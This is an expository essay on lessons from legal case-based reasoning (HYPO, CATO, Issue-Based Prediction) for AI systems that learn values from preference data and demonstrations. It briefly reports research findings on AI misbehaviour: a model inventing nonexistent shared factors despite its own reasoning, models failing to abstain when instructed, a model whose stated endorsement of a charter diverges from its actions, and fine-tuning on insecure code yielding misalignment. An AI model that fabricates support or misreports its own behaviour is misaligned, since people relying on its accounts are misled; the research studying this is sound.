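# Lessons from legal case-based reasoning for learning values from examples

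## Examples, precedents and the problem of generalizing

Case-based reasoning means settling a new case by comparing it with earlier cases whose outcomes are known. Judges in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, decide many cases this way. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have written programs that construct arguments from past cases and record what mattered in each one. AI developers now also rely on judged examples, mostly to teach systems norms and preferences that nobody has managed to write down in full. A *value learner* is a system that learns norms or preferences from such examples, most of which include a verdict but no reason.

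In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared two fathers on their way to church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering. The other takes off his own hat and says, "Look: this is the right way to behave on such occasions." The second son has to work out whether it matters that his father removed his hat, which hand he used, or when he did it. Hart used the first father to illustrate legislation and the second to illustrate *precedent*, a decided case that serves as authority for deciding a later one. Developers train a value learner much as the second father teaches his son.

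### Demonstrations and preferences

A demonstration is a prompt paired with a desired answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations by adjusting its parameters to make each answer more probable given its prompt. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way to align a model with a constitution, a written set of general principles. But the training target doesn't indicate which feature of the answer made it good.

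Preference data ask less of the people who supply them. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer, so each record is a triplet of prompt, preferred answer and rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain the appeal: people find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give either one a calibrated score. The scores come from a statistical model, nearly always the Bradley–Terry model:

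P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

The *reward model*, the network that computes r, is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs one number. For each triplet, the training loss is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.05 when the preferred answer scores three points higher than the rejected one and about 3 when it scores three points lower. The optimizer adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes it, developers pretrain a language model, fit a reward model to annotators' comparisons, and then fine-tune the language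 model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The second step produces a function that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), that number represents whatever aspects of the answer the annotators were using on the sampled pairs. The data never included the annotators' reasons. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, picking one response over another "fails to capture the rationale behind preference decisions." The comparisons also don't record absolute quality. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the differences unchanged, so two dreadful answers and two excellent ones can produce the same record.

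When annotators disagree, the fitted scores of the two answers are closer together, but the reasons for the disagreement are lost. If half of the annotators choose A because it is brief and half choose B because it is thorough, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as if no one had a preference. Qin and colleagues showed that pairwise choices from a mixed group cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences, however many are collected, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses this result.

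Scores cannot represent some patterns of choice. For example, annotators may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality dominates each comparison. Pukdee and colleagues proved that in such cases training approaches the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, giving the most weight to the pairs that appear most often in the data.

### Two verdicts and the rules that fit them

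Suppose a *case base*, the stored set of decided cases that a system reasons from, has two entries. In the first, a manager asks for an employee's diagnosis on an ordinary working day, and the verdict is not to disclose it. In the second, a paramedic asks for a patient's diagnosis at the scene of an emergency, and the verdict is to disclose it. Both verdicts fit the rule that only medical staff may know a diagnosis, but they also fit the rule that disclosure is right when somebody's health depends on it now. These rules conflict if a manager asks while the employee is lying unconscious on the office floor, and the two decided cases don't settle which rule to follow.

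| Case | Verdict in the case base | Role rule | Urgency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager asks on an ordinary day | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Paramedic asks in an emergency | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Manager asks, employee unconscious | None | Withhold | Disclose |
| Off-duty paramedic asks about a neighbor | None | Disclose | Withhold |

The Bradley–Terry formula shows where the data has a gap. The score of disclosing minus the score of withholding can be written as b + m + u, where m counts only if the recipient is medical staff and u counts only if the situation is urgent. If 88% of annotators choose to withhold in the first case and 88% choose to disclose in the second, the fitted differences are −2 and +2, so b = −2 and m + u = 4. The verdicts determine the sum of m and u but not how it splits between them. For the manager beside the unconscious employee, the difference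 is −2 + u. The predicted probability of disclosing is 12% if u = 0, 50% if u = 2 and 88% if u = 4, and all three values fit the existing data perfectly. Ten thousand more labels on the first two kinds of case would make the estimates of −2 and +2 more precise but would not help determine u.

A trained network will still give some answer in the third case, so something other than the verdicts must determine that answer. Several experiments suggest that it is often the model's earlier training. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model on different sets of documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American ones. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on chat transcripts that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favored affordable items in areas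 like art and transportation, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports what amounts to a large-scale version of the diagnosis example. Its models acted as dispatchers who choose one of five trading ships for a route. Before fine-tuning, some models read documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the profit motive favored the same choice. On new problems where the motives conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit-trained model took the profitable option 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the answer went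 against the model's earlier training. These cases outweighed the 8,028 that fit both motives, reducing charter choices from 90% to 13% in the first model and profitable choices from 92% to 46% in the second.

These are toy settings, and the experimenters made the data ambiguous on purpose. A real preference dataset covers tens of thousands of varied prompts and will distinguish between many rules that the ship problems could not, but it still seems to leave plenty of room for models to generalize differently. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When scoring answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma rated variations of "Love" highest, while the one built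 on Meta's Llama favored variations of "Freedom." The stage of pretraining can matter too. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, fine-tuned successive snapshots of a model on the same examples of insecure code. Some snapshots came out more misaligned on unrelated questions, while others came out slightly safer.

### What a precedent records

A common-law precedent contains more information than a preference label. The court's written opinion sets out the facts, the outcome and a reason for it, which lawyers call the *ratio decidendi*. The opinion usually includes more facts than the decision needed. Caputo considers the extra facts useful because later judges can compare them with the facts of new cases.

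Suppose the paramedic's case had gone to court. A man collapses at work, the company nurse tells a paramedic the man's diagnosis, and the man later sues the nurse. The court finds for the nurse because the paramedic needed the diagnosis to treat him. Months later, another nurse tells a manager the diagnosis of an unconscious employee, who also sues.

The second court may *follow* the precedent. If the manager was on the phone to the ambulance service, passing on what the nurse told him, the earlier reason arguably covers him too. Or the court may *distinguish* the precedent, declining to follow it because the two cases differ in a relevant way. For example, the manager was not treating anyone, and the nurse could have spoken to the ambulance crew herself. The first decision then remains right on its own facts but applies to fewer cases than it seemed to. A court with enough authority may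 also *overrule* the precedent by declaring the first decision wrong, and later courts then stop treating it as a precedent. Lower courts can generally distinguish a higher court's decision but cannot overrule it.

The stated reason narrows the possible rules further than the verdicts alone could. "The paramedic needed the information to treat him" is evidence against the pure role rule, under which an off-duty paramedic could find out about a neighbor, but it does not settle whether a manager on the phone to an ambulance counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a central philosophical problem of the subject is when two cases are the same, or similar enough, for the earlier decision to affect the later one. Caputo grants that several rules may fit the precedents equally well. Judges then choose among them case by case, on grounds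 such as justice or policy, and write down reasons that later judges can use.

### Where courts and annotators differ

Preference labels lack the authority of precedent. Under *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts stand by earlier decisions, a judge sometimes has to follow a ruling she disagrees with because of who decided it. A preference label is evidence of what one person favored under particular instructions and time pressure, and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, two reasonable annotators may disagree. Caputo argues that judging and AI alignment "share the same structure," with training data in the place of precedent. This is too strong if it suggests that a set of labels works like a body of case law.

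Each side in court also has a motive to find whatever difference between cases hurts the other, whereas nobody argues for the rejected answer in a preference pair. The losing party can often appeal, too. Buyl and colleagues stress that annotators face no comparable review. Case law develops slowly enough for courts to correct it, but the judgments behind a deployed model can spread across millions of conversations at once.

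They also tried to measure how annotators use their freedom. They took 21 principles from an earlier project on public input to AI constitutions and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two answers each principle favored. They then looked at the pairs where at least one principle favored an answer and no two principles conflicted. In the harmlessness portion of an Anthropic dataset, the human label went against the principles in 28.9% of these pairs. In a second dataset, from Peking University, the figure for general preferences was 14.4%. These figures are not error rates, because the annotators had not worked from that list, GPT-4o may have misread a principle, and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Still, the annotators did not have to defend their choices, whereas a judge who departs from settled principle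 has to say so and defend the decision.

### Three questions

These differences limit what value learners can borrow from law, but the two still share problems. Anyone who decides new cases from old ones has to answer three questions.

Generalizing from a case requires knowing which differences between cases matter. The manager differs from the paramedic in training, in employer and in what he can do for the patient. They probably differ in height too, but that seems irrelevant. Researchers in AI and law have mostly dealt with this problem by listing the relevant features in advance, either as factors, which are present or absent, or as dimensions, which come in degrees.

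Precedents can conflict. One line of cases may protect employees' privacy against managers while another favors disclosure in emergencies, and a case about an unconscious employee falls under both. A reward model represents this conflict as a score difference near zero, or as a preference for whatever its earlier training happens to favor. But a court has to say which consideration prevails, and formal accounts of precedent try to work out what that decision commits later courts to.

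A predicted probability of 88% does not explain the step from the old cases to the new one, since the role rule and the urgency rule can each produce that figure. Asking the model may not help either. When Baines and colleagues questioned their charter-trained dispatcher in ordinary chat, it endorsed the charter about as often after the 164 contrary examples as without them, although after those examples it followed the charter in only 13% of the cases where doing so cost money.

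## HYPO: comparing cases along dimensions

A lawyer who wants a court to follow an old case has to say what it has in common with the new one, and the other side will reply with the differences. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley, at the University of Massachusetts, built HYPO, a program that generates such arguments for trade secret disputes. Given the facts of a dispute, it searches 33 decided cases for relevant precedents and prints an outline of the arguments for each side. According to *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006), earlier legal programs had used examples, but HYPO was the first to use actual precedents.

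US law protects a trade secret if the information has value and its owner made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner, as plaintiff, must also show that the defendant misappropriated the information, either by using it while knowing it was confidential or by getting it through dubious means, such as bribery. Defendants usually answer that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it themselves.

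### From facts to dimensions

Courts can treat cases as similar even when their facts look very different. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water all counted as relevantly similar to an automobile, because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that compared the objects by their everyday properties would probably not group them.

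HYPO compares cases along *dimensions*. Each dimension is a scale from facts that most favor one side to facts that most favor the other. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes each dimension as having prerequisites, which are the facts that must hold for it to apply. A dimension also has a "focal slot" for the fact that makes a case stronger or weaker, and a rule for which side a change in that fact helps. In the dimension for disclosed secrets, the focal slot is the number of outsiders who learned the secret from the plaintiff, and a higher number weakens the plaintiff's position.

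Few of the 13 dimensions are continuous. The one for security measures has eight points, from minimal precautions up to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Several others have only two points, such as whether the plaintiff and defendant had a nondisclosure agreement. A few have just one. For example, if the defendant paid a bribe, that helps the plaintiff, but if the defendant didn't, the dimension doesn't apply and the defendant gets no credit.

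### Searching a car without a warrant

Nobody can draw a space with 13 dimensions, so Bench-Capon explains the idea with an area of law that needs only two. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant. Courts make an exception for automobiles when the police have probable cause and the search is urgent enough. Urgency runs from an object that cannot move to a car in transit on a highway. Privacy runs from something in plain view in a public place to an intimate body search. Dividing each dimension into three ranges gives nine regions:

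| | Little urgency | Some urgency | Extreme urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little privacy | Dimensions conflict | No warrant needed | No warrant needed |
| Some privacy | Warrant needed | Trade-off | No warrant needed |
| Strong privacy | Warrant needed | Warrant needed | Dimensions conflict |

In the middle region, a court has to decide how much urgency outweighs how much privacy. The two trade off at a constant rate if the boundary is a straight diagonal, and at a changing rate if it is curved. The bottom right corner is harder, because an intimate search to stop an immediate threat to the President's life is at the decisive end of both dimensions. No rate of exchange will settle that case, so the court has to prefer one value to the other.

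A precedent is one point in this space. Suppose a court upheld a search without a warrant, and an analyst scores that case 6 out of 10 for urgency and 4 for intrusion on privacy. A new search that scores 8 and 3 was more urgent and less intrusive, so the precedent supports it *a fortiori*, with even greater force. If the new search scores 8 and 6, it was more urgent but also more intrusive, and each side has an argument. If it scores 3 and 6, it was less urgent and more intrusive, so the precedent doesn't help the police.

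Bench-Capon gives two reasons why Rissland and Ashley did not fit a boundary to the precedents statistically. They wanted to model lawyers, who don't reason that way, and they had far too few cases. A typical case uses no more than four or five of the 13 dimensions, and Bench-Capon estimates that fitting a boundary would take hundreds or even thousands of cases. Scarcity is less of a problem for a value learner trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. But even with enough data, a fitted boundary gives no argument for putting a new case on one side of it.

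### How HYPO selects a precedent

HYPO first goes through its library of dimensions and lists the ones that apply to the new case. It also lists *near misses*, dimensions for which only some of the prerequisites hold.

Next, HYPO arranges the precedents in a *claims lattice*. The new case is at the top, and every precedent that shares at least one dimension with it is below. One precedent is more *on point* than another if it shares all the dimensions that the other shares with the new case, plus at least one more. If precedent A shares the dimensions for disclosures and security measures with the new case, and precedent B shares only disclosures, A is more on point than B. If precedent C shares only competitive advantage, the lattice doesn't rank it against either A or B.

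Counting shared dimensions would put A above C, but it would treat every dimension as equally important. Ashley and Rissland (1988), in *Waiting on Weighting*, call their approach "least commitment", meaning that HYPO puts off weighing considerations against each other for as long as possible. A reward model does roughly the opposite, since it gives each answer a single score.

To start the argument for one side, HYPO picks a precedent which that side won and which no more on-point precedent for the other side outranks. It then produces an argument in three steps, or "plies":

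1. One side cites the precedent and points out what it shares with the new case.
2. The other side distinguishes the precedent, and cites counterexamples: cases at least as on point that came out the other way.
3. The first side rebuts, mainly by distinguishing the counterexamples.

### USM v. Marson Fastener

*USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, a Massachusetts case from 1979, concerned the manufacture of blind rivets and depended largely on whether USM, the plaintiff, had taken adequate security measures. The precedents in the top row of HYPO's lattice for the case are *Space Aero v. Darling*, *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries*. *Space Aero* is the only one that the plaintiff won, so HYPO cites it for USM. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the new case and *Automated Systems* shares two, but those two are not among the three, so neither precedent is more on point than the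 other.

Marson responds first by distinguishing *Space Aero* on the ground that the plaintiff there, unlike USM, had not disclosed secrets to outsiders. Marson could also distinguish the cases on a dimension they share. For example, if the defendant in *Space Aero* had gained a larger competitive advantage from the information than Marson did, then the plaintiff there had a stronger claim than USM has. Marson can then cite *Automated Systems* and *Crown Industries* as counterexamples, because defendants won both and both are as on point as *Space Aero*.

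In the rebuttal, USM looks for differences that would stop those two cases from governing its own. It can also emphasize any dimension on which it is stronger than a plaintiff who won. Finally, it can show that a weakness isn't fatal by citing a plaintiff who was at least as weak on the same dimension and won anyway. *Data General* looks like a good candidate for disclosures to outsiders, since Ashley and Rissland report that the plaintiff won despite having disclosed its secret to 6,000 of them. If plaintiffs have both won and lost after wide disclosure, the outcome probably depends on some other dimension. If USM's outsiders were free to talk, Marson could reply that the outsiders in *Data General* had agreed to keep the secret.

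### Why only some differences are distinctions

USM and the plaintiff in *Space Aero* must have differed in many ways that Marson could not use. A difference counts as a distinction only if it puts the side citing the precedent in a weaker position than the side that won it.

Suppose a plaintiff won despite disclosing its secret to 100 outsiders, and two new plaintiffs cite the case. One told 10 outsiders and the other told 190. Both counts differ from the precedent's by 90, so a symmetric similarity score based on that difference treats the two plaintiffs alike. But the plaintiff who told 10 has a stronger claim than the one who won, so pointing out the difference would only help it. For the plaintiff who told 190, the difference is a reason not to follow the precedent.

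The direction reverses when the other side won the precedent. In *Midland-Ross*, the plaintiff had told 100 outsiders and lost. When HYPO cites that case against Crown Industries, which had told fewer than ten, Crown can point to the smaller number to distinguish its case. So whether a difference matters depends on who won the precedent and who is citing it, as well as on the distance between the cases. As Rissland and colleagues write of similarity in law, "It can depend on one's viewpoint and desired outcome." Ashley's *Defining Salience in Case-Based Arguments* (1989) shows HYPO slanting its description of a single case to suit opposing sides.

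This reasoning assumes that moving further in one direction along a dimension always favors the same side. That seems reasonable for the number of people who know a secret, but less safe for some of the qualities that annotators judge. For example, bluntness might improve an answer up to a point and then make it worse, in which case an a fortiori argument from a fairly blunt answer to a very blunt one would fail.

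### Hypotheticals as probes

HYPO is named after *hypotheticals*, the made-up cases that law professors and Supreme Court justices use to test an argument. Rissland and Ashley were at first mainly interested in how experts invent them. The program creates them by modifying a real case along one of its dimensions.

*Crown Industries* shows how this works. Crown made a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers and accused another company, Kawneer, of copying it. Ashley and Rissland gave HYPO the facts of the dispute as if it were new. The most on-point precedents, *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, both favored the defendant, because in each the plaintiff had disclosed its secrets to outsiders and lost. *Data General* would have helped Crown, but the outsiders in that case had promised confidentiality and Crown's had not, so that dimension was only a near miss. HYPO therefore proposed a variant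 in which Crown's outsiders had made the same promise. In the variant, *Data General* shares two dimensions with Crown's case and outranks both of the defendant's precedents. This tells the lawyers on either side that finding a confidentiality agreement would change the argument.

Hypotheticals can also help locate a boundary. If a plaintiff who told 10 outsiders won and one who told 100 lost, a new plaintiff who told 40 falls in between. A lawyer can ask what should happen at 20, then at 60, and see where the intuition changes. The program can generate these questions, but a person has to answer them. Bench-Capon thinks the finished system made less use of this idea than its designers might have hoped.

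That seems a pity, because value learners could use the technique. A researcher could take the case of a paramedic who asks for a patient's diagnosis in an emergency, replace the paramedic with a manager, and ask annotators again. Their answer helps separate the role rule from the urgency rule, and in the trading-ship experiments a small share of such cases had a large effect. The difficulty is knowing which feature to change, which HYPO determines from its list of dimensions.

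### What HYPO leaves to people

People wrote that list by hand, and some of its choices look rough. One dimension combines the time and money a defendant saved on development, and Bench-Capon finds it unclear how the two are combined. Another covers the percentage of disclosures made under restriction, but HYPO recognizes only 0% and 100%. Omissions are more serious, because HYPO cannot treat a difference between cases as a distinction if no dimension covers it. CATO, a later program with 148 cases from the same area of law, used 26 features, 12 of which had no counterpart in HYPO.

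There is also little evidence on how well HYPO argues. Ashley's dissertation, *Modelling Legal Argument* (1988), compared its output with court opinions in four cases and concluded that it "compares favorably to that of judges and attorneys." In the Crown dispute, for example, HYPO chose *Midland-Ross* as the defendant's best case, and the court had relied on it too. This is encouraging, but four cases is a small sample, and Ashley had built the program himself.

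HYPO also gives no verdict, because Ashley held that law has "no right answers," only competing arguments. The program can report that one side has the more on-point precedents, and Vincent Aleven, who built CATO with Ashley, later tested whether HYPO's criteria for selecting cases could predict outcomes. But when someone asks for the diagnosis, a value learner must either disclose it or not. A pair of opposing arguments would at least show a developer what the choice depends on, which a score difference near zero does not.

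### Language models and three-step arguments

Language models can now write HYPO's kind of argument in fluent prose. Ashley and other researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have tested whether these arguments are faithful to the cases, and whether the models refrain from arguing when no precedent fits. If no stored case shares a dimension with the new one, HYPO's lattice is empty and the program has nothing to cite. But a system that retrieves the nearest precedent by text similarity will return one however poor the fit.

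Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, gave eight models invented trade-secret cases in sets of three, a current case and two precedents. Each case was a list of about 12 factors, and each factor favors the same side in every case it appears in. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, extract the factors that each of the models' arguments attributed to each case, and compared them with the original lists.

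When the precedents did fit, every model's false attributions numbered less than 10% of the factors supplied. Omissions were more common. GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the available factors and GPT-4o-mini only 42%, so some arguments were accurate but skipped distinctions that a competent opponent would raise.

In another 30 sets, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, and the prompt told the models to say so and stop. GPT-4o did this in 26 sets, Alibaba's QwQ-32B in 17 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 15. Three of the eight models never stopped. One model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if it found no common factors, but then claimed two that did not exist.

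In *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, Zhang and Ashley (2025) tried adding a checker. One call to the model drafts each step of the argument, and a second, which they name the Factor Analyst, compares the draft with the lists of factors and can end the process. They ran 90 sets with no shared factors and another 90 in which each precedent had gone against the side that was supposed to cite it. The right response in both was to abstain, and the table gives the share of sets in which each model did so.

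| Model | No shared factors: alone | No shared factors: with checker | Wrong outcomes: alone | Wrong outcomes: with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 13% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 27% | 0% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | 42% | 1% | 92% |

The checker doesn't seem to have achieved this by blocking good arguments. When the precedents did fit, the systems with a checker used between 89% and 97% of the factors, which would be hard if they often refused to argue. Having two models argue against each other without a checker made almost no difference, with abstention rates between 0% and 7%, apparently because both models were willing to argue without a fitting precedent.

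GPT-4o abstained in 87% of the sets without shared factors in one study. In the second study it abstained in none, even when the prompt explicitly instructed it to abstain. The second study worded its prompts differently and used shorter cases, with four to six factors each, but it isn't clear which difference mattered. All of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

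When cases are already lists of factors, though, a few lines of ordinary code can check whether two lists overlap before a model writes anything. Producing those lists from the text of a real case is harder, and both studies skipped that step by supplying the factors in advance.

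## CATO and Issue-Based Prediction: comparing cases by factors

CATO is a program that teaches beginning law students to argue from cases. Ashley built it with his doctoral student Aleven at the University of Pittsburgh, where Ashley had moved in 1989 to join the law school and a research center on learning. The students had to learn which differences between two cases count as distinctions, which distinctions the other side can explain away, and how. As in HYPO, the cases concern trade secrets.

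### From scales to lists

Aleven and Ashley replaced HYPO's dimensions with *factors*, typical patterns of facts that are either present or absent in a case. CATO has 26 factors, 13 favoring the plaintiff and 13 favoring the defendant. For example, one factor for the plaintiff is that the defendant bribed an employee, and one for the defendant is that competitors could discover the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering).

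The absence of a factor usually favors neither side. Security measures are the exception, because neglecting them hurts the plaintiff, so CATO has one factor for taking them and another for taking none. As Bench-Capon notes in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021), a case can have neither factor if the plaintiff did something to protect the secret but not enough to count in the plaintiff's favor.

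CATO's factors lose information that HYPO kept. HYPO worked from the facts of a dispute, but in CATO an analyst reads the facts and gives the program only a list of factors. A plaintiff who disclosed a secret to ten outsiders and one who disclosed it to 6,000 can get the same factor, and the program then cannot argue that the first has the stronger claim. The analyst also decides, before any argument begins, at what point a fact starts to favor one side, such as how many disclosures count in the defendant's favor. In HYPO, the two sides could still argue about that point.

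This did little harm in teaching, since the students were practicing how to compare cases rather than how to describe them. Most later researchers adopted factors too, because sets of factors are easy to compare. But Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue in *Factors, Issues and Values* that in practice the presence of a factor is often a matter of degree.

Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues also discuss a problem with the assumption that a factor always favors the same side. Henry dislikes jogging when it is hot and when it is wet, but he enjoys jogging in the rain on a hot day. A list with separate factors for heat and rain, each counting against jogging, will give the wrong answer on hot, rainy days, however many of Henry's past decisions it draws on. They conclude that analysts have to avoid such combinations when they choose the factors. That may be feasible for one area of law, but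 judgments about what makes a good answer in conversation probably contain many more such combinations. For example, a joke and bad news may each be fine in a reply, but not together.

### Sorting the differences

Bench-Capon uses an example with two precedents, which he calls *Deceived* and *NoMeasures*, and an undecided case called *Bribed*.

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
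|---|---|---|---|
| *Deceived* | Plaintiff | Security measures, deception by the defendant | Secrets disclosed to outsiders, information available elsewhere |
| *NoMeasures* | Defendant | Bribery | Secrets disclosed to outsiders, information available elsewhere |
| *Bribed* | Undecided | Security measures, bribery | Secrets disclosed to outsiders, product open to reverse engineering |

The plaintiff in *Bribed* will want to cite *Deceived*. To see how the defendant can respond, one can sort CATO's factors by the side they favor and by the case they appear in:

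| | In both cases | Only in *Deceived* | Only in *Bribed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the plaintiff | Security measures | Deception | Bribery |
| Favors the defendant | Disclosed to outsiders | Available elsewhere | Reverse engineering possible |

That makes six groups. The seventh contains the 20 factors that appear in neither case, and the comparison ignores them.

*Deceived* can serve as a precedent because the two cases share factors. Only two cells contain distinctions, which are differences that make this plaintiff's case weaker than that of the plaintiff who won. The first cell holds factors favoring the plaintiff that appear only in the precedent, here deception. The second holds factors favoring the defendant that appear only in the new case, here the possibility of reverse engineering. If both cells were empty, the precedent would apply a fortiori.

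The other two differences help the plaintiff: the defendant in *Bribed* paid a bribe, and the information was not available elsewhere.

The useful cells change when the defendant won the precedent. Suppose the defendant in *Bribed* cites *NoMeasures*. Both cases involve bribery and disclosure to outsiders. The plaintiff now looks for defendant factors found only in the precedent and plaintiff factors found only in the new case. There is one of each: the information in *NoMeasures* was available elsewhere, and the plaintiff in *Bribed* took security measures.

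### Downplaying and emphasizing a distinction

Some distinctions are more serious than others, and CATO ranks them with a *factor hierarchy*. The hierarchy has the 26 factors at the bottom, 11 abstract factors (such as whether the defendant used questionable means) in the middle, and five legal issues at the top. The links between levels represent reasons. Bribery and deception are reasons to conclude that the defendant used questionable means, while reverse engineering the product is a reason to conclude that it did not.

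When reasons conflict, it is sometimes obvious which is stronger. A promise not to disclose the secret matters little if the plaintiff later waived confidentiality. But if a defendant both deceived the plaintiff and reverse-engineered the product, the hierarchy doesn't determine whether the defendant used questionable means. That may depend on details that the factors leave out.

In *Bribed*, the defendant's first distinction is that nobody deceived the plaintiff. The plaintiff can *downplay* it by pointing to the bribe, because bribery and deception both support the same abstract factor, questionable means. This reply is a *substitution*. The second distinction is that competitors could have reverse-engineered the product in *Bribed*. The plaintiff can answer with another substitution, since competitors in *Deceived* could have obtained the information elsewhere and the plaintiff still won.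 In a *cancellation*, a factor for one side offsets a factor for the other, as the waiver offsets the promise.

If *Bribed* had involved no bribe, the defendant could again point out that nobody deceived the plaintiff, but this time no other factor would support a finding of questionable means. The defendant could therefore *emphasize* the distinction, since this plaintiff, unlike the one in *Deceived*, could not show that the defendant had obtained the secret improperly.

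A downplay is more persuasive when the two factors are close together in the hierarchy. Without a hierarchy, it is easy to generate replies that have the right form but make little sense. In Bench-Capon's example, from a formal version of the method, the plaintiff in *Bribed* could argue that the lack of deception doesn't matter because the information, unlike that in *Deceived*, was not available elsewhere. The two formally cancel because one strengthens the plaintiff's position and the other weakens it, but how the defendant obtained a secret has nothing to do with whether other people were selling it.

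Two factors with the same parent are not always interchangeable. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues think it makes little practical difference whether a defendant used bribery, theft or deception. They are less sure that disclosing a secret in a public forum is equivalent to particular competitors already knowing it. Both are reasons to conclude that the information is known, but one could be much more damaging than the other.

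The same structure could apply to the nurse who tells a manager the diagnosis of an unconscious employee. Unlike the paramedic's case, this one lacks the factor that the recipient is medical staff. If the abstract factor above it is that the information reaches the people treating the patient, a manager who is on the phone to the ambulance service can substitute for medical staff. He can't if the abstract factor is that the recipient has a professional duty of confidentiality. The earlier verdicts fit either version, so whoever draws the hierarchy has to choose between them, and anyone who disagrees can see the choice.

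### Argument schemes

An *argument scheme* is a standard pattern of argument with a list of questions that can defeat it. In 2007 Adam Wyner and Bench-Capon rewrote CATO's moves as schemes of this kind. In simplified form, the main scheme for a plaintiff looks like this:

- The precedent and the new case share certain factors for the plaintiff and certain factors for the defendant.
- The plaintiff won the precedent, so the shared plaintiff factors outweighed the shared defendant factors there.
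- Therefore, the plaintiff should win the new case.

The second step is open to doubt, because the precedent may have had other factors that made the difference. The critical questions test for this and for conflicting authority:

1. Did the precedent have a plaintiff factor that the new case lacks?
2. Does the new case have a defendant factor that the precedent lacked?
3. Did the defendant win another case that is at least as on point?

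For *Bribed*, the answer to all three questions is yes. The first is yes because of deception, the second because of reverse engineering, and the third because *NoMeasures* shares two factors with the new case, as *Deceived* does. Each yes is an objection to the argument, and the plaintiff can reply with a further scheme for substitution, cancellation or distinguishing the counterexample.

Henry Prakken, Wyner, Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson later expressed such schemes in ASPIC+, a formal framework for arguments that attack one another. Roughly, an argument survives if it can be defended against every attack that succeeds. This makes the structure of the dispute precise, but somebody still has to judge which attacks succeed, because the form of an argument doesn't determine, for example, whether bribery should count as much as deception.

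Researchers have also proposed using these schemes to explain the output of machine-learning systems. The learned system predicts an outcome, and a case-based program running alongside it constructs an argument for that outcome. Bench-Capon examines such an explanation of a win for the plaintiff in *Bribed*. The explanation lists the three objections and replies to all of them, but a reader cannot tell which replies were needed or which ones worked. A more basic limitation is that the case-based program's argument may be a good reason for the prediction but have nothing to do with how the learned system reached it.

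### CATO in the classroom

Aleven and Ashley tested CATO in a first-year legal writing course. Some students worked with the program, while an experienced instructor taught others in small groups. Both groups improved about equally at basic argument skills, such as choosing and distinguishing cases, but the instructor's students got better grades on a more demanding writing assignment.

This is stronger evidence than Ashley had for HYPO, which was four comparisons with court opinions. It suggests that the argument moves are real skills that people can learn from explicit instructions. The writing assignment also shows the limits of these moves, because a legal memo has to combine several cases into an argument about the whole dispute, and a student can know every move without being able to do that well.

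### Predicting outcomes one issue at a time

CATO, like HYPO, produces arguments and leaves the decision to its user. Ashley and another doctoral student, Stefanie Brüninghaus, adapted it into a program that predicts who would win, called Issue-Based Prediction (IBP).

A program that predicts every case needs some way to go beyond its precedents. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues show why by counting the possible conflicts between factors. With 13 factors for each side, each side can have 2^13, or 8,192, combinations. Pairing every combination for one side with every combination for the other gives 2^26, or about 67 million, possible conflicts. Some precedents settle many of these, because a plaintiff who won would also win with more factors in its favor. Even so, no court system is likely to have decided enough cases to settle them all.

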